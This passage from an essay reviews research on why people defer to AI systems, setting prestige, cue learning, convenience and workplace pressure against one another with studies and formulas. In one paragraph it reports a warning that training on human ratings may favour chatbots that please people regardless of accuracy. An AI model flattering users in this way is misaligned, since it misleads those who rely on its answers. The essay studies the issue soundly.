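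That argument has few defenders, but it is better than their number might suggest. A chatbot talks like a knowledgeable person, and Yakura and colleagues think this might trigger people's ordinary strategies for social learning. Many users get something useful from chatbots and know that many others use them too. In the theory, learners look for signs that a source is worth copying, and nothing about that requires the source to be human.

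### What carries over from hunters to chatbots

Visible success carries over to AI most easily. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go, in four of five games. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research which found that the quality of professionals' moves had hardly changed since 1950, then rose suddenly after the match. Players improved partly by adopting the program's moves and partly by devising new ones afterwards. They could see who had won, so success bias is enough to explain why they paid attention.

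Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such score, so people can judge it by its popularity instead. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release, and the press repeated the figure, so even people who had never tried it knew that many others had.

However, a chatbot's large number of users is weaker evidence of its quality than a hunter's crowd of followers is of his skill. Following a hunter takes time and favours, so those who do it presumably think he is worth the trouble. Opening a chatbot takes seconds and often costs nothing, so people may use it even if they don't think highly of its answers. Some people also use it because their employers told them to. And most of this use is private. Anyone on the allotment can see the queue at plot nine, but a newcomer learns about other people's chatbot use from what colleagues happen to mention or from the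 news.

If the newcomer starts using the system because her colleagues do, she may be copying them. In that case, her colleagues are the prestigious sources, and she may have no opinion of the system itself. The system has prestige for her only if her colleagues' behaviour leads her to give its answers more weight.

Learners defer to a prestigious person in exchange for access, but this part of the theory does not apply to chatbots. A chatbot answers anyone who opens it, whether or not they show deference. Subscribers pay the company, but the price does not depend on how much they admire the chatbot.

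Users don't owe a chatbot favours or courtesies in return for its teaching, and this removes a limit on its popularity. When many learners court one hunter, each can expect fewer lessons, so some would do better with a less famous teacher. A chatbot can teach the next user as well as it taught the last, so crowding gives nobody a reason to go elsewhere. The absence of favours and courtesies also makes prestige harder to observe, because they are how people show respect for a hunter. Researchers instead have to look at how much weight people give a chatbot's judgement and whether that depends on who else relies on it.

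A human source also has a personal stake in its reputation. A hunter who teaches badly may lose his followers and their help. An AI system has no such stake and loses nothing when a user leaves, but its developer loses money and perhaps its good name. This gives the developer a reason to make the system accurate, but a fairly weak one, because it will probably never hear about a single error, such as a dealership mispricing one van on the system's advice.

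The developer also gains when people like an answer, whether or not it is right. Many developers train chatbots with human feedback, adjusting the system to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this may favour systems that please people. A hunter could also flatter his followers, but they would still see whether he brought back meat.

Finally, according to the theory, learners copy more than the skill itself. They may copy a successful hunter's diet or lucky charm along with his technique. Chatbot users could also copy a chatbot's vocabulary, tone and way of laying out an argument. They can also ask it about anything. A hunter who is asked about a fever may suggest the healer, but a general-purpose chatbot answers legal questions as fluently as cooking questions, so its users get little warning when they leave the subjects on which it has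 proved itself.

### Equally near to everyone

The weight formula that Morgan and colleagues wrote for people gives a rough idea of what could follow if people treat AI systems in the same way. In the formula, a source's weight rises with its prestige $P$ and falls with its distance $D$ from the learner. A human expert is close to some people and far from others. An AI system is about equally close to everyone with a phone, so if a learner is choosing between two AI systems, A and B, the distance terms cancel:

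$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} = \frac{(1+P_A)^{s}\, e^{-dD}}{(1+P_B)^{s}\, e^{-dD}} = \left(\frac{1+P_A}{1+P_B}\right)^{s}$$

Prestige is the only remaining influence on whom people choose to learn from, whatever the distance penalty $d$. This resembles the simulation without a distance penalty, in which the whole population followed one individual once prestige sensitivity $s$ reached 1.5.

Suppose that 1,000 people choose between two equally good AI systems, and 600 pick A. More groups of 1,000 then choose in turn, each knowing only what the previous group chose. If $s$ is 1, A gets about 600 users every time. If $s$ is 2.76, the value measured in people, A gets about 750 in the second round, 960 in the third and practically everyone in the fourth. Older choices would also have some influence, which would slow A's rise but not reverse it.

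Distance matters when an AI system competes with a human expert for followers. If the two have equal prestige, the distance penalty is 1.5, and the system is at distance zero from everyone, then the expert's closest colleagues are equally likely to copy either one. For somebody two units away from her, the expert's weight is $e^{-3}$, or about a twentieth, of the system's. The system gains followers everywhere, and they add to its prestige, which makes the expert's colleagues more likely to copy it too.

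Yakura and colleagues describe a similar pattern of many users around a few AI systems, and compare it to early broadcasting. They also simulated a network with one source whose opinion never changed. The source had far more influence at a hub of the network than at a random position, and it reached individuals who had no direct contact with it.

Distance in the formula need not be physical, so AI systems are not equally near in every sense. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that language models do worse in languages with little written training material. Some people also distrust machines. If they distrust all AI systems about equally, they will turn to human sources more often, but this will not help smaller AI systems catch up with larger ones.

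The figure of 2.76 is the least secure part of this illustration. It comes from groups of ten in which everyone saw exactly how often each member had been copied and had to copy somebody on every trial. People have only a vague idea of how many others rely on an AI system, and they can choose not to rely on any. AI systems may also differ far more in the size of their followings than ten people in a short game. If one system had a hundred times the following of another, a sensitivity of 2.76 would imply odds of more than 300,000 to one in favor of choosing the more popular system. Yet people do take up lesser-known systems for other reasons. The language model LLaMA, for example, attracted attention because it was small and therefore cheap to run.

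Morgan and colleagues repeated their first simulation with other population sizes and got similar results. But they chose the sensitivity in those runs themselves, so the runs show the effect of a given sensitivity in a larger population, not whether people in a larger population would have that sensitivity. In their experiment, where distance played no part, influence was on average less concentrated than in the simulation. They attribute this to participants also seeing who had been accurate. People who can see how well different AI systems perform may likewise be less drawn to the most popular one.

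### Five predictions

The account still makes predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. Where people can see results, their trust follows them. A baker who uses AI to forecast tomorrow's bread sales finds out tomorrow whether it was right. Her reliance on it should rise after good forecasts and fall after bad ones, and other bakers' opinions should matter little. Jiang (2025) found something similar in experiments on choosing partners. When people knew which partners were bots, they chose the bots less at first, but the bots gradually outcompeted humans as people learned how each kind behaved. Choosing a partner is not the same as taking advice, though.

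Two results would count against the prediction: reliance staying the same after a long run of visible errors, or popularity keeping a large influence when feedback is plentiful. Robin Hanson expects something like the second, arguing on his blog Overcoming Bias that people greatly over-emphasise prestige even when they have better evidence. Confirming the prediction still wouldn't favour prestige over convenience as an explanation, since people also stop using a calculator that gives wrong answers.

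2. Where people can't see results, popularity fills in. Suppose two groups of trainees see the same price from the same AI system, and one group hears that most experienced dealers consult it. That group should move further towards the price, and the gap between the groups should be wider when sales take months than when they happen the same day.

The prediction would fail if the gap were equally wide in both cases or if there were no gap. People should also discount popularity that they know doesn't reflect skill. Once the trainees learn that head office requires the dealers to consult the system, the number of dealers who do so should lose most of its effect. If it keeps its effect, the trainees are probably responding to the number itself rather than to what it suggests about skill.

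3. Visible deference breeds more deference. If experimenters give one of two equally good AI systems a small lead at random and show people the running totals, the lead should grow. In the weight formula it grows smoothly, so that at a sensitivity of 2.76 a system with 51% of past choices gets about 53% of the next ones. *The marginal majority effect* (2026) reports a more abrupt pattern in several recent experiments, with a jump in an option's chances as it overtakes its rival. A worse option always became locked in when the jump was large enough to offset the effect of quality, and rarely did otherwise.

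Leads that disappeared would count against the prediction. A growing number of users would not be enough to confirm it, because social proof could also attract users by making AI use seem normal. People would also have to give the leading system's answers more weight.

4. Standing spills over beyond the domain in which a system has proved itself. Trainees who have watched an AI system price vans well should give more weight to its advice on, say, a tenancy dispute than trainees who have not, though less than they give to its advice on vans. The evidence from people gives only modest grounds for expecting this. In the Cornish clubs that Brand and Mesoudi studied, members' prestige did not win them votes to represent the group in a quiz.

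The prediction fails if the system's success with van prices makes no difference to how people treat its legal advice. But some spillover is reasonable, because a system that is good at one thing may well be good at another. A fair test would therefore give people evidence that the two skills are unrelated in this system, perhaps by showing them its poor record on tenancy disputes. If its success with van prices then had no effect, people would have been making a reasonable guess about its skill, and the test would show no sign of prestige carrying over by itself.

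5. Trust drops when results, or other people's respect, visibly fail. The weight formula doesn't produce this by itself. A source's prestige fades once nobody copies it, and at the slowest rate that Morgan and colleagues tried, it falls to about 45% after four steps. But everyone in that simulation was equally skilled, so nobody ever had cause to give up on a leader. Something has to start the fall, such as a public mistake. Even then it may be slow. In online programming contests, Morgan and colleagues note, people are more likely to copy previously successful entrants even when somebody else's design is now better.

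If people defer to an AI system because others respect it, they should defer less when it loses that respect, even if it still works just as well for them. Suppose the trainee hears that the best dealers in the country have stopped consulting the system. Her own pricing has been working as well as before and the system is as quick as ever, so someone who valued it only for convenience would keep using it. If she keeps giving its figures as much weight, the dealers' respect was probably not what had persuaded her.

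## The tool account: reliance without respect

People rely on thermometers and calculators without granting them any status. According to the tool account, people rely on AI in much the same way, which can be explained without the psychology of status. The trainee at the dealership may use the system's prices because she has learned how often they turn out right, because the system is quick and saves her from bothering a colleague, or because she has read its reasons and finds that they make sense.

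### Learning what a cue is worth

A cook whose oven thermometer reads ten degrees too high can still use it. After a few underbaked cakes, she learns to wait until it reads ten degrees above the recipe's temperature. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can correct in the same way for an AI system that is overconfident or underconfident.

Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was. They had to say whether the AI was right, and they found out immediately. The colours really had equal numbers of dots, so watching them carefully was no help. Participants could do well only by learning what the confidence figure was worth, and over 50 trials most of them did:

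| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a simple rule. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the person's estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right is

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

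Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how much attention she pays to its confidence. After each trial she compares $v$ with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the adjustments, and they can differ between right and wrong answers. This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe conditioning in animals.

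On average, participants began with $b$ at 0.60 and $w$ at 0.69. When the AI reports 80% confidence, a person with those values puts the AI's chance of being right at about 83%. If the AI is wrong and both learning rates are 0.1, $b$ falls to about 0.52 and $w$ to about 0.58. The next time the AI reports 80% confidence, she puts its chance of being right at about 79%. The equations don't refer to other people, yet their predictions matched 75% of participants' judgements, where guessing would match half.

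The rule has limits. When the confidence figure was reversed, 44% of participants were still doing little better than chance late in the experiment, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. By the end they mostly ignored the figure instead of reading it backwards. Participants also got 50 immediate corrections, whereas the trainee has to wait weeks for each van to sell. And a percentage conveys much less information than a conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that conversation could make people's trust either better or worse calibrated.

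People may learn how useful other people's behaviour is in the same way. This bears on a possible objection from defenders of the prestige account, that Li and Steyvers gave participants nobody else to watch. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 people. In one, participants chose repeatedly between two coloured squares and saw which square most others had chosen. The majority's choice was usually rewarded for some participants, and the minority's choice for the rest. Everyone then chose between two new colours. On the first choice, 92% of those who had done well by following the majority followed it again, compared with 30% of the others.

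Another of the experiments suggests that a single process handles both kinds of cue. Participants learned less about a colour's value when other people's choices had pointed to the same square than when the colour was the only cue, as though the two cues competed. So someone who picks the most popular AI system may simply have learned from experience that popular things tend to be good, and may treat popularity as one more cue to quality.

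*Social learning through associative processes* similarly argues that animals can learn a strategy such as "copy successful individuals" from their surroundings instead of inheriting it. Schultner and colleagues also simulated individuals who started with no preferences and came to copy the majority, the old and the successful. They count copying the successful as prestige bias, but it is closer to success bias because the cue in the simulation was a person's overall success, not the respect that others showed.

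Their model also allows for people favouring the majority before they have earned any rewards. Rewards within the experiment can't explain that initial preference. It could come from a lifetime of experience or from an inherited bias, and the experiments don't show which.

Learning a source's track record also differs from deferring to sources in general. In *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning*, Pärnamets and Olsson (2020) found that people trying to avoid electric shocks learned how reliable a partner was separately from how safe each option was, and combined the two, which is how one would treat an instrument. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* raises the possibility that people also value following advice in itself, out of respect or because they assume that advisers know things. Track records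 can't explain that part of advice-taking, so standing may still play a role.

### Convenience without trust

A tool can be useful even to someone who thinks poorly of it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering, one from a human and one from AI. Some of the explanations were wrong. The students first saw the pairs without source labels, then with labels that were correct in one round and swapped in the other, and thought aloud as they chose.

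In Pal and colleagues' study, students trusted their teaching assistants, who had taught the material before and knew where people struggled. But the students avoided asking them for help because they were afraid of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI a great deal, even though they described it as shallow, bad at mathematics and liable to make things up. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one of them said. The researchers conclude that trust depended on how much the students thought a source knew, while reliance depended on access, privacy and the absence of judgement.

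A sample of eight students, recruited through class forums and referrals, can show that this pattern exists but not how common it is. The evidence of reliance is also mostly self-reported. One student liked being able to check the AI's answers in private, and a student who checks an answer before using it has not deferred to anyone. High use with low trust is therefore good evidence that people consult AI for convenience, but weaker evidence that they adopt its judgement for the same reason.

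The fear of bothering a teaching assistant also fits the theory of prestige, in which learners must give something in return for access to a respected source. A student who finds this too demanding may settle for a source she respects less. In this study, the teaching assistants seem to be the prestigious sources and AI the substitute that is easier to approach.

Survey data show a similar gap on a much larger scale, though they measure views of AI's social effects and its developers rather than trust in its answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them every day. A fifth of adults had asked them for medical advice. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while only 16% expected a positive one. In addition, 59% had little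 or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

However, someone can dislike AI and still believe what it tells her. She may even expect it to take her job because it does the work so well. In the same survey, 28% of adults said that chatbots made them better informed, and 5% said that chatbots made them less informed. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so more than half of users seem to think they learn something from them, whatever they think of the industry.

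### Accepting an answer to save effort

Convenience might also explain why people accept an answer once they have it, since checking takes work. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of thinking for herself.

They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs £1, but it costs 50p. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed ChatGPT to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

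People consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

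If people accept AI answers to save effort, they should do so more when they are rushed and less when they have a reason to think. Only the second happened. With a 30-second limit, people opened the chat on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a limit, and they followed wrong answers about as often. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because typing a question also takes time and may not save much when people have only 30 seconds. In the third experiment, some people earned money for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they were more discriminating, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

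Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of money without feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about obscure film details, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

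Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked the AI for advice less often than the others, on 4.9 questions out of six compared with 5.4 in one experiment, and on 4.5 compared with 5.3 in another. People who believed that the AI knew best should have consulted it at least as often when accuracy paid. The difference suggests that some participants had knowingly used the AI as a shortcut.

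Participants' confidence suggests that they weren't knowingly taking a shortcut, which should have left them less sure of their answers. Without payment, their average confidence was 30 out of 100 when they worked alone and 76 when they could consult the AI, though they were right much less often with the AI available. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once an answer was in front of them, or mistook fluent wording for knowledge. Participants never saw the system's name or anyone else's opinion of it, so they didn't need a new sign that others respected it in order to follow it, though what they had already heard about AI may have influenced them.

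Trust seems to matter too. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Convenience alone does not easily explain this, but cue learning can, since people can also trust a thermometer. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes cognitive surrender to overestimating what AI can do, which is different from wanting to avoid work.

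Outside the laboratory, the motives for deferring to AI can be hard to separate. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described giving up their judgement over what the AI was doing. They had deadlines they could not control, and they felt that the AI knew more than they did. The deadlines gave them a reason to save effort, while their feeling that the AI knew more was a first step towards granting it prestige.

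The comparison with a calculator also fits these cases poorly. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a student with a calculator hands over the arithmetic but still has to decide which sum to do. A student with a chatbot can hand over the reasoning as well, and then has no independent understanding of the problem with which to notice a wrong answer.

### Weighing the content

People may also follow AI because what it tells them makes sense. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have mental abilities for avoiding misinformation. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them, and listening would stop being worthwhile. Listeners therefore check whether the source is competent and well-meaning, whether the content fits what they already believe, and whether the arguments for it hold up. Hugo Mercier,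 one of Sperber's co-authors, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that these checks make people much less gullible than is commonly supposed.

The prestige account is compatible with people checking a source's competence, because prestige is one sign of competence. The competing explanation is that people check the content itself, regardless of who is speaking.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) examined whether AI persuades people through its reasons or because they defer to it. In one of the everyday moral dilemmas they used, a man has promised to sell his uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

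In the first of three experiments, 189 people read advice that ChatGPT had written. Some believed ChatGPT wrote it, and others believed a philosopher with a PhD did. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice influenced both groups about equally.

The second experiment gave 490 people a chance to learn how good the adviser was. They answered a dilemma, then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set to be either helpful or useless. The useless version advised one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the helpful version at 38 and the useless one at −33. Both versions then gave the same sensible advice about the original dilemma, either selfish or altruistic. The two kinds of advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart when the adviser had been helpful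 and about 29 points apart when it had been useless, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result counts against cue learning, because people had just seen how bad the adviser was and followed it anyway. But they had seen only three of its earlier answers, and a moral dilemma has no outcome to prove the advice right or wrong. One sensible answer also raised the useless version's rating from −33 to about 1, so people seem to have judged it largely by its latest answer.

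The last experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. Everyone received advice to sell the laptop, or in another dilemma a used car, for the seller's own benefit. Some read good reasons, some read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, and some read absurd reasons, for instance that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference could be chance or a real effect too small for the experiment to detect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish choice.

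Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one answer at a time, following each recommendation unless something in it looks obviously wrong. This is a weak form of vigilance, since people checked for nonsense but did not need an argument. It is also hard to be sure that a recommendation without an argument persuaded anyone, because no group answered the dilemma twice without advice. Some people may have changed their answers only because the summary reminded them of the higher price.

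### Where the accounts part

The explanations lead to different predictions about what would change a person's behaviour:

| Change | Cue learning | Convenience | Weighing the content | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI becomes slow or expensive | Its answers keep their weight | People use it less | Its answers keep their weight | People put up with some cost |
| It stops giving reasons | No change if it stays accurate | No change | Its answers lose weight | Little change |
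| Experts stop respecting it, but people know it is as accurate as before | No change | No change | No change | Its answers lose some weight |

Only the prestige account leaves room for other people's respect to matter once accuracy is known. Before then, anyone can reasonably treat respect as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the trainee thinks the pricing system is equally likely to be good, with 80% of its prices close, or mediocre, with 50% close, and that experienced dealers are three times as likely to respect a good system as a mediocre one. She should expect 65% of its prices to be close before she hears from the dealers, and 72.5% if she learns that they respect it.

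Now suppose she has watched 20 vans sell, and the system's price was close for 16 of them. She should expect about 79.4% of its future prices to be close. Learning that the dealers respect the system should raise this only to 79.8%, compared with a rise of 7.5 percentage points when she had no sales to go by. If their respect still has a large effect on her, she is responding to something other than its value as evidence.

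The prestige account also predicts that the effect will shrink as evidence improves, so finding no effect would not refute it. But if the bias is automatic, some effect should remain even when the evidence is good. People in the dot experiment by Morgan and colleagues still gave prestige some weight when they could see ten past trials. Ten trials leave enough doubt for a sensible person to want more evidence, though, so a proper test needs a much longer record.

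Even an effect that survived a long record could be a learned habit, if popularity had been a good guide for most of a person's life. To tell a habit from a fixed bias, experimenters could repeatedly show people that the more respected of two AI systems is the worse one. People who had learned to follow respect should then unlearn it, as most of Schultner and colleagues' participants unlearned following the majority. People with a fixed bias should keep returning to the respected system.

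## The pressure account: much deference to AI is not freely given

The prestige and tool accounts both suppose that people follow AI because they want to. The trainee at the dealership may have less choice, because she has to explain any large departure from the system's price to her manager in writing. Suppose that overruling the system and being right earns her 20 points of credit, overruling it and being wrong costs her 60 points in blame, and writing the explanation costs her 5. If she follows the system, she gets 0 whether it is right or wrong. With a chance $q$ of being right, she gains by overruling it only if

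$$20q - 60(1-q) - 5 > 0$$

She will overrule the system only when $q$ is above about 0.81, so she will use its price even when she is 75% sure that her own is better. If the manager stopped requiring an explanation, and gave no more blame for a mistake than credit for a success, she would overrule the system whenever $q$ was above 0.5.

On the pressure account, much deference to AI is like deference to a dominant person. People give way because resisting would leave them worse off, and they may think little of the AI. The AI need not threaten anyone, since an employer or a group of colleagues can penalize those who resist.

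### Respect that the group enforces

Robin Hanson goes further in *Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance*, arguing that prestige is itself a form of pressure. People have to respect whoever their group respects, or the group, rather than the prestigious person, will punish them. An academic reviewer who praised only the work she privately admired might not be invited to review again. A conference organiser who leaves out the expected speakers will suffer for it. Hanson reports that organisations have told him they don't object to his views but can't invite him because of what other people would say.

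For example, clients pay elite consulting firms partly for the firms' prestige, and Hanson thinks that a client who bought less prestigious advice would find other people less willing to praise or follow it. Similarly, a doctor who overruled a widely respected AI system and made a mistake might face harder questions than one who made the same mistake by following the system.

A commenter objected that groups enforce prestige only sometimes, and Hanson replied that he had never said prestige had only one function. His examples also come from professions where people judge each other publicly and depend on each other's good opinion. They show that enforcement happens, but not how much respect would remain without it.

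Studies of how people gain status offer a partial reply. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) used ratings from 2,751 people in 14 countries of how much 240 characteristics, such as physical strength or unreliability, raise or lower a person's status. Another 515 people, all American, judged what each characteristic reveals about someone's ability and willingness to help others and to harm them. The ability to help and the ability to harm were each associated with higher status when considered separately. When the researchers analysed all four measures together, the ability and willingness to help had standardised effects between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to harm had an effect of only 0.11 for men and an uncertain 0.06 for women, and willingness to harm had no reliable effect. Strength may bring status, for example, mainly because a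 strong person can protect the group.

This is good evidence against the idea that people gain respect simply by being dangerous. It doesn't answer Hanson, though, because Durkee and colleagues measured the harm the respected person could do, while Hanson is worried about harm from everyone else. A group might agree on who benefits it and then punish any member who fails to honour those people.

Anonymous behaviour is a better test. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, asked 496 people in four rural Colombian communities whom they considered prestigious and whom dominant. The same people then played games in which they could give to named neighbours, take from them, or pay to reduce what they had. The neighbours did not know who had made each decision. Prestigious people received more and lost less. Players were especially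 likely to take from dominant people and punish them, but dominant people also had more friends and received more gifts, perhaps because dominance often goes with local authority.

If people respected the prestigious only to please their neighbours, they should have stopped when their neighbours couldn't see them. Hanson could reply that people bring habits learned in public into an anonymous game. Giving someone a gift is also different from adopting their judgement. Still, the result makes it unlikely that enforcement is the whole explanation.

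Redhead and colleagues add that resisting a dominant person who has institutional power may be slow, harmful to those who try, or impossible. Villagers can anonymously take money from a bully, but employees have fewer ways to punish an employer, so the workplace offers the best evidence for the pressure account.

### When employers require AI

CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* reports that the AI vendor AIResumeBuilder.com surveyed 1,295 US business leaders and found that 24% of companies required AI use in every role and another 34% in particular roles. One in ten companies with a requirement said they had fired people who refused. According to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026), the consulting firm Accenture has told senior staff that they must show "regular adoption" of AI tools to win promotion, and it tracks their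 use. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article reporting that some employers set quotas for time spent on AI platforms or for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process.

Quotas like these measure whether an employee has used AI, not whether she has accepted what it told her. If she is only avoiding trouble, we would expect her to do only what her employer can see. There are signs of this. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees overstate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford who spoke to the Post, found that compulsory use may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and find ways to meet the requirement without thinking.

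Others avoid the tools. Fortune (2026) reports a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which 54% of workers said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. Another 33% had not used AI at all. In a survey cited in Korn Ferry's *The One AI Holdout* (2026), 29% of employees, and 44% of those from Generation Z, admitted to pushing back. Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds* describes some employees as undermining their companies' plans. Employers may not notice much of this. According to HRD's *Is your AI strategy driving employees away?*, 22% of workers would consider leaving a job that forced them to use AI in ways they did not support, but only 4% of employers saw resistance as a barrier.

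These figures need some caution because they come from vendors that gain when employers worry about staff not using new technology (WalkMe for the survey in Fortune, Writer for the one in Workplace Insight). Avoiding AI is also poor evidence of a low opinion of it. Fortune attributes the avoidance to fear of what will happen if the tools work too well, and someone with that fear may rate the AI's judgement very highly.

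Workers can also face pressure not to use AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but not how good the work was. Employees had a 68% chance of being trusted if they had not used AI and a 24% chance if they had. Fortune reports that many workers at first used AI secretly, against their employers' wishes. Pressure to use AI can't explain why people take it up when their bosses may think less of them for it.

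A field experiment at a large online education company in China further complicates this account. Sales staff there had an AI tool that suggested which teacher should give a prospective student a trial class. They had made little use of it before the experiment, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. The researchers made the tool compulsory for a time to measure its performance fairly. Staff kept using it after the requirement ended. One of the researchers, Professor Cao, told CUHK Business School that the team had not expected this.

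If staff had followed the tool only because they had to, their use should have fallen once the requirement ended. The requirement probably made them try something they had been avoiding, and their own experience then gave them a reason to continue. If so, pressure started the reliance and the processes in the tool account sustained it. This does not contradict Karunakaran's warning, because the requirement in China was temporary and concerned a tool with a specific purpose. Sales staff could presumably judge its results by whether students signed up. An employee who has to consume a fixed number of tokens each week may learn nothing about when AI is useful.

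### When an algorithm is the boss

An AI system comes closer to having power of its own when it assigns work, grades it or influences pay. A third of managers use AI for feedback on their staff, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, and some companies may be letting it help decide promotions. On delivery and ride-hailing platforms, algorithms do much of the managing.

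Suppose a delivery app cuts a courier's hours after a run of late arrivals, and she has no way to appeal. She complies because she can't do anything else, so her compliance isn't evidence that she agrees. If she could appeal in two minutes to a person who often reversed such decisions, her silence would suggest that she thought the decision was reasonable. Where people can't appeal, researchers therefore have to ask them what they think, because they will comply whether or not they agree. The power also still comes from the company, which chose the rules and could overrule the app.

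*Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) bears on whether algorithms gain respect from having power over people's work, because it measures the status of the people they manage. In the first of five studies, 229 full-time employees rated the status their job gave them at 5.14 on a seven-point scale, but at 4.67 when they imagined an algorithm replacing their boss. In another study, 802 people considered a data-management job, either for themselves or for a colleague. They rated the job holder's status at 3.69 if an algorithm was in charge, compared with 4.09 otherwise. People seemed to reason that work must be simple if an algorithm can supervise it.

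The last study used a real algorithm. The researchers asked 202 people to think of names for a coffee shop, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, commented on their first attempt and scored their second. The researchers said that the highest-scoring fifth would win a dollar. Half of the participants believed that the manager was a person, although everyone had the same algorithm. They rated their own status in the company's eyes, and their trust in the manager, before and after the task:

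| Rating out of 7 | Believed manager was human | Knew manager was an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own status, before | 3.50 | 3.08 |
| Own status, after | 3.63 | 3.17 |
| Trust in manager, before | 4.52 | 3.99 |
| Trust in manager, after | 4.62 | 4.33 |

Working for the algorithm did not narrow the gap in status. The gap in trust shrank from 0.53 to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

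An apprentice usually gains some standing from working under a famous master, so these results suggest that the power to grade and pay people does not give an algorithm much prestige. The evidence is indirect because Jago and colleagues did not ask about the algorithm's own status or measure how closely people followed its suggestions. Someone who distrusts an algorithmic manager may still do as it says to get the dollar. They also ran their last study before ChatGPT came out, when few people had talked to a language model.

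### Giving an AI a title

Companies can also give an AI high rank by changing its job title. Many call their products "assistants" to make them sound helpful. Four studies in *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) tested whether a grander title would attract more users.

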